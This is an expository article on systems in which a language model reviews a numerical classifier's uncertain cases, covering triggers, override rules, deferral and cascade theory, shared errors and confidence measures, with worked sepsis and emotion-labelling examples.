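# Language models as reviewers of numerical classifiers: when to call them, what to let them override, and how they fail

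## How a language model is placed over a numerical classifier

A numerical classifier is a statistical model that turns measurements or other input into a score for each possible label, such as sepsis or no sepsis, or malware or harmless file. Some decision systems let the classifier settle most cases and call a language model to review the rest. The language model looks at a case the classifier has already scored and may confirm, change or replace the decision. Published tests come from medicine, malware detection, plant disease, text classification and robotics. Most of them used small or old language models, so interpreting a result requires knowing which model was tested.

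Suppose a classifier in an emergency department combines a patient's pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results, age and medication every hour into a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. This hour the score is 0.62. An earlier version of the system would have raised an alarm, because its threshold was 0.6. The new version raises an alarm immediately above 0.75 and none below 0.5, but it calls a language model before deciding on scores in the uncertainty band between those values. The model reads the notes that doctors have typed since the patient arrived and answers yes or no to a list of signs, including fever, fluid in the lungs and a suspicion of bacterial infection. A fixed formula then ranks sepsis against 18 other conditions. The alarm sounds only if sepsis ranks in the top five and the model has found a suspicion of bacterial infection. This patient's notes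 describe heart failure and don't mention an infection, so the alarm stays off.

The patient is invented, but Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) tested these rules in two San Diego emergency departments, as described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. Their reviewer was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model much less capable than those of 2026.

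The classifier alone would have raised the alarm at the old threshold, so the missing alarm is an override, a final decision that differs from the classifier's because of the reviewer. The override is a corrected error if the patient turns out not to have sepsis, and a serious introduced error if the patient does have it.

Other systems of this kind run through the same parts in the same order:

input → score → trigger → reviewer → combining rule → action → log

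The trigger is the rule that decides which cases go to the reviewer. It may use only the score, as in the sepsis example, or it may use a semantic cue, which is something in the meaning of a text, image or scene. The reviewer gets the classifier's input, other material such as the doctors' notes, or both. The combining rule determines what happens when the classifier and reviewer disagree, and it can be very short. In *When to Call an LLM*, Udayagiri, Chouhan and colleagues (2026) use an ensemble of decision trees to label the emotion in each line of a conversation. If the ensemble's highest class probability reaches a threshold, its label stands. Otherwise, a label from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, replaces it. If the program cannot parse the model's reply, it keeps the ensemble's label. This is a safe default, the action the system takes when the reviewer gives no usable answer in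 time.

After acting, the system writes a log, a step that is easy to neglect. The log must include both the classifier's decision and the final one so that people can later count the overrides and separate those that corrected errors from those that introduced them. In silent mode, the system writes the log without acting, so its owners can study its decisions on live cases before anyone relies on them.

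### The basic measures

One table of invented counts is enough to explain the few measures needed to judge a reviewer. Suppose a classifier has scored 1,000 patients, of whom 100 turn out to have sepsis.

| Score | Patients | With sepsis | Without sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 120 | 36 | 84 | 30% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 230 | 16 | 214 | 7% |
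| 0 to 0.25 | 600 | 8 | 592 | 1% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Someone has to set a threshold to turn a score into a decision. With the threshold at 0.5, the system raises 170 alarms, 76 of them for patients who have sepsis. Its sensitivity (recall), the share of real positives it flags, is 76 out of 100, or 76%. Its positive predictive value (precision), the share of flagged cases that are real positives, is 76 out of 170, or 45%. Its false positive rate, the share of healthy cases it flags, is 94 out of 900, or about 10%.

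The false positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse. Even with a false positive rate of only 10%, more than half the alarms are false, because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it nine to one. If the hospital admitted twice as many patients without sepsis and nothing else changed, the positive predictive value would drop to 29%, but sensitivity and the false positive rate would not change.

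Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 0.75, the sensitivity falls to 40% and the false positive rate to 1%; at 0.25, they rise to 92% and 34%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without. Here the area is about 0.89; random scores would give about 0.5.

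The curve depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score turns a 0.9 into a 0.45 but leaves the curve unchanged. The scores can be read as probabilities only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A calibrated classifier's 80% scores are right 80% of the time. The classifier in the table is well calibrated for high scores but poorly calibrated for middle ones. Only 30% of patients with scores between 0.5 and 0.75 have sepsis, so reading 0.62 as a 62% risk would make the danger seem about twice as high as it is.

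Suppose a reviewer examines the 120 patients in that band and cancels 60 of the 84 false alarms but also 6 of the 36 real ones. Of its 66 overrides, 60 are corrected errors and 6 are introduced errors. Sensitivity falls from 76% to 70%, while positive predictive value rises from 45% to 67%. Cancelling 66 of the band's alarms at random would have lost about 20 real ones, so this hypothetical reviewer has added information that the score did not contain.

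### Why add a reviewer at all

A language model is usually added because the numbers lack the fact that would decide the case. Shashikumar and colleagues built their system because doctors' notes contain the first physical examination and the X-ray reading, which can confirm or rule out sepsis and which most sepsis classifiers never receive. More training data would not help, because the two classes can overlap in the available measurements, and further examples cannot separate them where they do. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call this ambiguity and distinguish it from novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data.

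Rare cases are also difficult for classifiers, and a language model can help because its training is much broader. Udayagiri and colleagues tested a tree ensemble and GPT-4o-mini on television dialogue that included 118 lines expressing disgust or fear. The tree ensemble almost never labelled those lines correctly, with an F1 of 0.033, while GPT-4o-mini reached 0.533. (F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, and 1 is perfect.) But a classifier can assign a high probability to a kind of case that was absent from its training data, so a system that calls the language model only when confidence is low will miss some of the cases that most need review. Hendrickx and colleagues note that systems usually detect novel cases with a separate filter, which compares each case with the training data and does not use the classifier's output.

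Money and time are the main reasons not to run a language model on everything, even if it does better on such cases. Udayagiri and colleagues put the cost of processing a million lines at $10 for the ensemble alone, $99 to $170 for GPT-4o-mini alone and $61 to $85 for the hybrid. The ensemble answers in under 10 milliseconds, while a call to the language model can take seconds. The hybrid's saving is modest because its trigger sends roughly half the lines to the language model. The San Diego hospitals used theirs more narrowly and needed about ten calls a day.

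### The safety engineer's objection

When a language model reviews a classifier's hardest cases, the less predictable component makes the final decision on them. The Simplex architecture, a safety design that *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies to systems with deep learning in them, does the opposite. A high-performance controller that is not fully trusted runs the machine in normal conditions. When a monitor detects danger, it switches to a simple, more predictable safe controller, which may do no more than stop the machine.

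Current advice on machines that act in the physical world follows the Simplex pattern. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends using language models and related models as constrained assistants in vehicles and drones, with an independent check on their output wherever engineers can formally specify what a correct output is. Practice in buildings is just as cautious. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of work on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, found no paper in which a language model issued safety-critical commands on its own. For anyone who wants to go further, it recommends safeguards including hardcoded fallback controllers and independent sensor watchdogs.

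The objection is serious, but the comparison is not quite fair. Simplex works because its fallback is verified and safe. In the middle band of the table above, the fallback is a classifier whose alarms are false 70% of the time, and there may be no safe action, because a missed sepsis and a needless course of antibiotics both do harm. A designer can, however, limit how much the reviewer decides. Under the sepsis rules, an alarm above 0.75 stands whatever the notes contain, and inside the band the language model only reports signs while a fixed formula does the ranking. This is fairly close to the constrained assistant that Zheng and colleagues have in mind. The emotion system is far from it, because GPT-4o-mini's label replaces the ensemble's.

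### Where the design comes from

The oldest forerunner of the modern hybrid is the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to C. K. Chow in 1957, when the task was reading printed characters automatically. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for a refusal. If the most likely label has probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the classifier should refuse whenever 1 − p is greater than c. With two labels, this gives a band of scores in which the classifier refuses. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the classifier decides only below 0.2 or above 0.8. The uncertainty band of a modern hybrid is Chow's refusal region, with the cases in it sent to a language model.

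Chow's rule does not account for what happens after a refusal. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, took this into account with a method they called learning to defer. They replaced the fixed penalty for refusing with the loss that the next decision-maker, such as a doctor or a judge, would incur on that case, and showed that the reject option is the special case in which this loss is constant. One of their examples is a classifier that does poorly on melanomas without pigment. It should ordinarily pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor does even worse on them, the classifier should decide despite its low confidence. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give a rule for when only errors count, which is to defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right on the case as the classifier's best guess. Their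 expert may have information that the classifier lacks, such as the doctors' notes in the sepsis system.

The third ancestor, the cascade, was designed to save computation. A model that needs little computation runs first, and a more demanding one runs only if the first answer looks poor. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, applied the idea to commercial language models. To predict the direction of the gold price from headlines, their system used GPT-J first, then J1-L, and GPT-4 last. A small scoring model graded each answer, and the system accepted GPT-J's answer if it scored above 0.96 and J1-L's if it scored above 0.37. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. It could outperform GPT-4, its strongest model, because on about 6% of the headlines GPT-4 was wrong and the far cheaper GPT-J was right. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient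 LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, still describes the typical cascade as a small language model followed by a larger one.

Deferral and cascades lead to the same formula. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that the best rule for two models is to pass case x on exactly when

p₂(x) − p₁(x) > c

where p₁(x) and p₂(x) are the chances that the first and the second model are right on that case, and c is the cost of the call. Suppose the classifier has a 55% chance of being right and a call costs the equivalent of 5 percentage points. A reviewer with a 70% chance is worth calling and one with a 58% chance is not.

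### When the "expert" may be the weaker model

An ordinary confidence trigger uses p₁ and ignores p₂. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this does no harm if the second model is equally accurate on every case, because a second opinion then helps most where the first model is weakest. Cascade designers often rely on a similar assumption. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) explicitly assumes that the large model is more capable. That assumption is unjustified when a general-purpose language model is placed over a classifier trained for exactly one task.

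On IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations, Udayagiri and colleagues found that the reviewer was weaker than the ensemble. GPT-4o-mini scored an F1 of 0.536 at its best and the ensemble 0.595, yet the hybrid reached 0.620. The two models failed on different lines. GPT-4o-mini did better near the start of a conversation and worse after a long exchange, and the trigger selected enough of the lines where it did better. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, since the team chose the threshold on the same test data that produced the score. Replacing the ensemble with a stronger classifier gave mixed results. Still, Kondadadi and Ortega (2026), in *L2D-Clinical*, report the same pattern in medical text, where GPT-5-nano was well behind the classifier overall yet improved the result on a selected 7% of sentences. They present this as a departure from earlier research, which they say assumed the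 expert was better, although the melanoma example had shown years before that a weaker reviewer can help.

So a reviewer with worse average accuracy may still be worth calling. The greater danger is calling one that doesn't help, since low confidence in the classifier is no evidence that the reviewer will do better. Some cases are hard for both. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested this on cascades of language models with simulated confidence scores. When the scores reflected only whether the current model was right, adding a third model raised accuracy on four of five benchmarks. When equally accurate scores also reflected difficulty that the models shared, the gain disappeared because the cascade kept sending later models questions that they also got wrong.

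Whether the language model outperforms the classifier also depends on which language model is used. On the television dialogue, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.631 and the ensemble scored 0.561. Udayagiri and colleagues then tested Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, on the same lines, and it scored below the ensemble under every prompting method. An operator who changed only the language model, from GPT-4o-mini to Llama-3-8B, would have ended up with a reviewer weaker than the classifier it reviewed.

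## Working out whether a review can improve the decisions

A review affects accuracy only through its overrides. Corrected errors raise accuracy and introduced errors lower it. With three or more labels, an override can also swap one wrong label for another, which makes no difference. The net gain in accuracy is therefore

net gain = r × (c − i)

where r is the share of all cases that go to the reviewer, c is the rate of corrected errors among those cases and i is the rate of introduced errors among them.

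Multiplying every count in the previous section's invented sepsis table by ten gives 10,000 patients. The classifier would raise an alarm for all 1,200 patients with scores between 0.5 and 0.75. The reviewer cancels 600 of the 840 false alarms in this band and 60 of the 360 real ones. So r is 1,200/10,000 or 0.12, c is 600/1,200 or 0.50, and i is 60/1,200 or 0.05. The net gain is 0.12 × (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.054, which means 540 fewer errors and a rise in accuracy from 88.2% to 93.6%.

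The difference c − i is also the reviewer's accuracy minus the classifier's accuracy on the reviewed cases, because the cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. In the band, the reviewer is right about 900 of the 1,200 patients (75%) and the classifier about 360 (30%). The reviewer's accuracy on the other 8,800 patients doesn't affect the result. A reviewer that was right 75% of the time everywhere would lower accuracy from 88.2% to 75% if it were run on all 10,000 patients, but it would still be very useful in the band.

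The weaker language model tested by Kondadadi and Ortega could help in this way because it was right on 89% of the sentences it received, against 83.4% of all sentences. But the advantage can disappear quickly as the reviewed share grows. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) used Gemma 4 31B, which scored 87.5% alone, as a fallback for a specialised model that scored 92.7%. When Gemma answered the 10% of 1,218 prompts on which the specialised model was least confident, accuracy was 93.4%, a gain of about eight correct answers that could be due to chance. When Gemma answered half of the prompts, accuracy fell to 87.7%. Over the additional 40%, Gemma introduced about 69 more errors than it corrected.

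### When a missed case costs more than a false alarm

Accuracy counts all errors equally. Suppose a missed case of sepsis does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. The reviewer then prevents 600 units of harm by cancelling 600 false alarms, and adds 60 × 10 = 600 units by cancelling 60 real ones. Its review raises accuracy by 5.4 percentage points but does not reduce total harm, and the calls still cost money.

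To compare errors with the price of calls, a designer needs to express both in money. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose a "price of error", the most an organisation would pay to avoid one mistake. Their worked example for a medical diagnosis comes to about $333. That figure counts only malpractice payouts, so including the harm to patients would raise it. Even at $333, calls that cost one cent each are worth making if they prevent one more error than they introduce in every 33,000 calls. In medicine, then, the errors a review introduces are likely to matter far more than the price of the calls.

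When mistakes are expensive, there is also less reason to call the stronger model only sometimes. Zellinger and Thomson tested 2025 models on difficult mathematics questions, with no charge for delay. They found that running the stronger model on every question generally beat a cascade once a mistake cost more than $0.10. The exception was a cascade whose first model, Llama 3.1 405B, was unusually good at detecting its own errors.

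### When a contrary verdict should prevail

The net gain describes a reviewer's effect over many cases. For a single case, the designer has to decide whether the classifier's score is high enough to survive a disagreement. This is easiest to work out in odds. If the classifier's decision has probability p of being right, its odds are p/(1 − p), and after a contrary verdict

odds after review = classifier's odds ÷ L

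L, the likelihood ratio of the contrary verdict, is how many times more likely the reviewer is to contradict the classifier when the classifier is wrong than when it is right. Doctors combine test results in the same way, and *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* gives the ratio for a positive result as sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), where specificity is the share of real negatives that a test leaves unflagged. For a reviewer with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity, L is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, whether it contradicts a positive or a negative.

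| Classifier's calibrated score for its decision | Odds before | Odds after a contrary verdict | Chance the classifier is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 0.85 | 5.7 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.26 | 21% |

When the reviewer disagrees with a decision, the decision should stand only if its score is above the reviewer's own accuracy, here 0.85, provided the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity are equal. A decision scored 0.95 should therefore stand, but one scored 0.60 should not. If both kinds of error are equally bad, there is no point in calling the reviewer about a case scored 0.95, because neither answer should change the decision.

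If a reviewer's sensitivity and specificity differ, its yes and no answers should get different weights. A reviewer with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity rarely misses a real case but raises many false alarms. Its no has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.05 = 14 and can overturn a positive decision with a classifier score of up to 0.93. Its yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.30 = 3.2 and can overturn a negative decision only if the classifier is less than 76% sure of it.

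The break-even point moves when one kind of error is worse than the other. If a missed sepsis is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an alarm is worth raising whenever the chance of sepsis exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. A patient with a calibrated score of 0.60 still has a 21% chance of sepsis after a reviewer that is right 85% of the time has answered no, so the alarm should stand. That reviewer should be allowed to cancel only alarms with scores below 0.36. In the hospital example, 60 of the 660 patients whose alarms the reviewer cancelled had sepsis. That is exactly 1 in 11, which is why the gain vanished.

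All of this requires calibrated scores, which the classifier in the invented table does not give in its middle band.

### What shared errors do to the ratio

Dividing by 5.7 assumes that the reviewer errs equally often whether the classifier is right or wrong. This assumption fails if the two systems tend to err on the same cases. For example, in a set of 2,000 cases with a calibrated score of 0.95, the classifier is wrong on 100, and a reviewer might be right on 1,700.

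| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's errors that the reviewer repeats | 15 | 60 |
| Contradictions that would correct an error | 85 | 40 |
| Contradictions that would introduce an error | 285 | 240 |
| Likelihood ratio of a contradiction | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Chance the classifier is right after one | 77% | 86% |

The reviewer's accuracy is 85% in both columns, but its contradictions of the classifier deserve much less weight in the second. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the general algebra, in which a covariance term increases the agreements between two tests and reduces both kinds of disagreement by the same amount. Here that amount is 45 cases, which is more than half of the potential corrections but less than a sixth of the potential new errors, so the ratio of corrections to new errors falls. When the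 reviewer is more accurate than the classifier, subtracting the same number from both raises the ratio. A designer therefore has to measure the ratio on the cases that will go to review.

Shared difficulty can also lower the reviewer's accuracy in the very band where the system calls it. If a reviewer is right on 85% of all cases but on only 65% of those in the band, the ratio there drops from 5.7 to 1.9 and the break-even score from 0.85 to 0.65. A formula that Zellinger and Thomson prove makes this cost visible:

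hybrid's error rate = (1 − r)e₁ + r·e₂ − Cov(reviewed, classifier wrong) + Cov(reviewed, reviewer wrong)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the error rates of the classifier and the reviewer over all cases. The first two terms give the result of choosing cases for review at random. The first covariance is large when the trigger selects cases the classifier gets wrong, and the second is large when the reviewer also gets those cases wrong. In the hospital example, if the reviewer erred on 25% of cases both inside and outside the band, random selection would give an error rate of 13.4% and the trigger would reduce it to 6.4%. The improvement would be smaller if the reviewer's error rate were higher inside the band.

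If nobody has measured the overlap, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* suggests repeating the calculation with low, moderate and high correlation. Low correlation is probably unrealistic when one language model reviews another. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as fact checking and code review. The underlying correlation between errors was about 0.6 for open models from different families. It was typically close to 1 for repeated answers from one model, so taking the majority of three answers from the same reviewer achieved almost nothing. The errors of a numerical classifier trained on measurements may be less correlated with a language model's, but that needs checking too.

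The check requires only a set of cases with known answers. The share that the classifier gets wrong and the reviewer gets right is the most that any trigger could gain. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) states the limit for any number of models: a system that picks one of their answers can be right only when at least one of them is. Real triggers can fall far short of this limit. On a mixture of benchmarks, a perfect choice among 15 models would have beaten the best single model by 4.4 points, but a router trained to choose among them recovered only about 9% of that, a gain indistinguishable from zero.

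### A test on nine sets of human judgments

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of the errors that a classifier and its reviewers share. The classifiers were two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which read a text and return a probability for each permitted answer. The reviewers were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their vendors' cheaper and faster tiers. Each system judged 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion, such as whether a chatbot's reply was coherent, and the researchers compared these verdicts with human ones. The combinations came from seven public benchmarks and were grouped into nine panels.

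They then replayed the recorded verdicts as cascades, sending Jev's least confident verdicts to a language model. The table gives the best cascade on each panel. Its last column compares that cascade with the best single judge, either Jev or one of the language models.

| Panel | Reviewed | Corrected errors | Introduced errors | Gain over Jev (points) | Gain over best single judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
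| RiceChem (chemistry answers) | 99 of 819 | 29 | 25 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| HealthBench (health chatbot replies) | 136 of 406 | 32 | 15 | +4.2 | +2.0 |
| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 1,546 of 1,548 | 284 | 30 | +16.4 | 0.0 |
| FED-Turn (dialogue turns) | 294 of 600 | 51 | 27 | +4.0 | −5.2 |
| FED-Dialogue (whole dialogues) | 232 of 233 | 30 | 12 | +7.7 | 0.0 |
| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 159 of 352 | 36 | 14 | +6.3 | +0.6 |
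| LFQA (long answers) | 187 of 358 | 27 | 15 | +3.4 | +0.6 |
| USR-TC (dialogue replies) | 213 of 360 | 36 | 24 | +3.3 | +0.3 |
| USR-PC (dialogue replies) | 85 of 299 | 23 | 6 | +5.7 | +1.3 |

Review improved on Jev alone on every panel. It also beat the best single judge on five of the nine, but never by more than 2 points. These gains are optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same data that they scored. When they chose it on one half of the data and tested it on the other, the largest average gain over the best single judge was 1.5 points, and on six panels the cascade did worse than that judge. Cascades that started with the Decider gained at most 1.7 points even with the favourable thresholds, largely because the Decider was already the best single judge on most panels. More expensive reviewers, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave similar results.

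A cascade can beat its reviewer only on the cases it doesn't send to the reviewer, because on the rest it gives the reviewer's answer. On HealthBench, the cascade kept Jev's verdict in 270 of 406 cases. Only Jev was right on 18 of those, and only Gemini on 10. That difference of 8 cases accounts for the cascade's entire 2.0-point gain over Gemini, and it could easily be due to chance.

HealthBench also gives a real example of the likelihood-ratio test. Gemini contradicted Jev on 47 of the reviewed cases and was right in 32. Among the cases that Jev kept, where Jev was more confident, Gemini would have contradicted it 28 times and been right in only 10. The likelihood ratio for the reviewed cases was 3.1, whereas calculating it from Gemini's overall accuracy of about 80% would have given 3.9.

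On the LFQA panel, the cases that were hard for Jev were also hard for Luna. Jev's accuracy was 86.5% on the cases it kept and 52.4% on those it passed on, while Luna's fell almost as steeply, from 85.4% to 58.8%. Errors overlapped most where Jev was most confident. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven panels with graded scales and found that 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated the same wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Some of these errors may be disputed labels, since the human raters had often disagreed. That can't explain the result on HealthBench, where the doctors were unanimous on 11 of the 12 sampled errors and the language models still repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts.

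These results apply most directly when the classifier and the reviewer read the same text. A sepsis reviewer reads notes that the classifier never received, so it is more likely to be right where the classifier is wrong. A cascade that adds no accuracy can still save money. On seven of the nine panels, a Jev-first cascade designed to match the best language model cost less than half as much as that model.

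### Alternatives to price first

Moving the classifier's threshold adds no work per case. In the hospital example, where a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cancels all 1,200 alarms in the band. This removes 840 false alarms and adds 360 missed cases, for a net reduction of 480 errors. The reviewer reduces errors by 540, so only 60 of those required a reviewer. The reviewer beats both thresholds only if a missed case is between 0.8 and 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and it is most useful at about 2.3 times. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (Iqbal, Asif and colleagues, 2026) added a language model to a detector that missed 12% of ransomware. The detector's area under the ROC curve was 0.9989, which suggests that lowering its threshold would have fixed the problem with less work.

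Recalibration can help when the classifier ranks cases well but its scores are consistently too high or too low. On the learners' essays, Jev agreed with the human score 38 points less often than the human raters agreed with one another, mostly because it marked too harshly. Sending nearly every essay to Gemini recovered 16 of those points. Rao and Callison-Burch instead shifted the scores for each criterion by a fixed amount estimated from other labelled examples. Jev and the language models then trailed the raters by at most 8.4 points on any panel, or 16.2 points if the raters' scores were also given their best shift. Changing the question can also help more than a review. On FED-Turn, asking Jev for a position on a scale instead of a choice between labels beat every cascade, at about 1/650 of Gemini's cost.

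If the deciding facts are in text, a designer can extract them and retrain the classifier with them as extra inputs. This requires labelled cases, and perhaps a language-model call for every patient, but it can correct errors outside the range of a narrow review. In the hospital example, 240 of the 1,000 patients with sepsis score below 0.5. A reviewer called only for scores between 0.5 and 0.75 never reviews them, but a classifier that included signs from the notes might score some of them higher.

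The last alternative is to send the case to a person, using the same trigger. *HARISSA* (2026), which tests language models on local devices, found that handing over 8.7% of medical exam questions removed 32% of the system's wrong answers, nearly four times as many as handing over the same number at random. The workload can vary greatly between groups. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026), labelling Somali news at 90% reliability meant handing over 42.9% of articles, compared with only 9.5% under a single threshold for all languages. People make mistakes too, and estimates of their benefit often rest on a guess about how many errors they will catch. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) calculates that sending 1,385 of 5,000 cases to clinicians could correct about 603 errors, but this assumes that they would catch 70% of the errors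 they received.

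## Setting the confidence trigger

A confidence trigger reduces the classifier's output to a single number and calls the reviewer when that number crosses a threshold. The designer has to choose how to compute the number and where to set the threshold, using labelled cases that the classifier did not train on.

### Top probability, margin and entropy

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of leaves into rust, blight and healthy, and returns these probabilities for two of them.

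| | Rust | Blight | Healthy | Top probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.23 bits |
| Leaf B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 bits |

Top probability is the largest probability, and margin is the largest minus the second largest. Entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of label i. It ranges from 0, when one label has all the probability, to 1.58 bits for three labels, when all are equally likely. The two leaves have the same top probability. The classifier is less certain about leaf A by margin, because rust and blight are nearly tied, but less certain about leaf B by entropy, because both of the other labels remain plausible.

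For a yes-or-no classifier, it makes no difference whether the trigger uses top probability, margin or entropy, because all three rank cases in the same order of confidence. With two labels, the margin is twice the top probability minus one, and entropy falls as the top probability rises.

With more labels, the choice of confidence score still seems to matter little, and top probability is a sensible default. Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, had LLaMA-2 13B pass questions to LLaMA-2 70B. Selecting those questions by top probability worked slightly better than selecting them by entropy on all five question sets. Bouchard compared five scores calculated directly from language models' token probabilities and found that the choice changed the gain from a second model by at most 1.3 points on any benchmark. No score was best on all of them. Rafe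 and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, cite earlier work in which no method consistently beat top probability at deciding which answers to withhold.

### Disagreement between models

A classifier can be confidently wrong because of an accident of its training. Others trained on different data or by different methods may not make the same error, so disagreement among classifiers is also a sign of possible error. If five classifiers vote, the entropy of the votes is 0 when they are unanimous, 0.72 bits when they split 4–1 and 0.97 bits when they split 3–2. Vote entropy does not reveal an error that all five make.

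*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) applies the idea to repeated answers from one small language model. The method groups answers that mean the same thing, calculates the entropy over the groups and calls a larger model when the entropy exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the mean entropy of the questions that the small model answered correctly, out of only 15 calibration examples per dataset. A mean of so few values is unstable. The mean is also a poor threshold because many correct answers will have entropy above it and go to the larger model unnecessarily.

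### Conformal prediction sets

A conformal predictor returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard method. It uses a score for how unusual a label would be for a case, most simply 1 minus the label's probability. With n labelled cases and a permitted error rate α, the designer calculates this score for the true label of each case and takes the (1 − α)(1 + 1/n) quantile as the cut-off. For 99 cases and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the set for a new case contains every label with a probability of at least 0.30. Leaf A then gets the set {rust, blight} and leaf B gets {rust}.

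*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets a set with several labels as uncertainty, a set with one label as confidence, and an empty set as a sign that the case is too unusual for any label. A trigger could therefore send a case to review whenever its set is empty or has several labels. Which cases it sends still depends on the measure. An adaptive version adds labels, starting with the most likely, while their total probability stays within the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.80, it gives leaf A one label and leaf B two, the reverse of the simple version.

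The guarantee is easy to misread because it applies to the average over all cases. Suppose 40% of cases get two-label sets that always contain the truth. The other 60% get a single label, which nobody reviews, and those labels can be right only 83% of the time while overall coverage is still 90%.

### A second model that predicts errors

The trigger can also be a small trained model that takes the classifier's probabilities as input, perhaps with some features of the case. To train it, Jitkrittum and colleagues describe scoring each labelled case +1 if the second model corrects the classifier's error, −1 if it introduces an error, and 0 otherwise. A regression learns to predict this score, and the system calls the second model when the prediction exceeds the cost of a call. To build the trigger, the designer needs the second model's answers only for the training cases.

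Predicting whether the classifier is wrong is easier, because it requires no answers from the reviewer. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) did this in *Regime-Conditional Verification* for three classifiers that label chatbot exchanges safe or unsafe. They trained a separate error predictor for each verdict, because a wrong "safe" verdict misses something harmful, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. The separate predictors beat a shared one in all 60 paired comparisons. Other yes-or-no classifiers should probably have separate predictors too.

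### L2D-Clinical

In April 2026, Kondadadi and Ortega published L2D-Clinical, a trained trigger for medical text. GPT-5-nano reviews two classifiers, BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, which are existing small language models trained on biomedical and clinical text. Kondadadi and Ortega fine-tuned each one for a single task. The trigger is a logistic regression that estimates the probability that the classifier is wrong and calls GPT-5-nano when that probability exceeds a threshold. Of its 18 features, 5 measure the classifier's uncertainty and 13 describe the text, including its length and whether it contains certain words.

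In the first task, BioBERT classifies sentences from medical case reports by whether they describe an adverse drug event. The error counts below follow from the accuracies on 500 test sentences.

| System | Errors | F1 | Sentences sent to GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT alone | 26 | 0.911 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano alone | 83 | 0.765 | 500 |
| Random selection | 31 | 0.903 | 35 |
| Top probability below 0.95 | 23 | 0.921 | 11 |
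| L2D-Clinical | 21 | 0.928 | 35 |
| Perfect choice between the two | 16 | 0.945 | 10 |

L2D-Clinical raised accuracy from 0.948 to 0.958, or by five sentences in 500. Selecting the same number of sentences at random lowered accuracy, so the trained trigger clearly selected well. But a plain confidence threshold of 0.95, the best of five that Kondadadi and Ortega tried, removed three errors with 11 calls. The trained trigger removed two more errors with 24 more calls, and those two errors could easily be chance.

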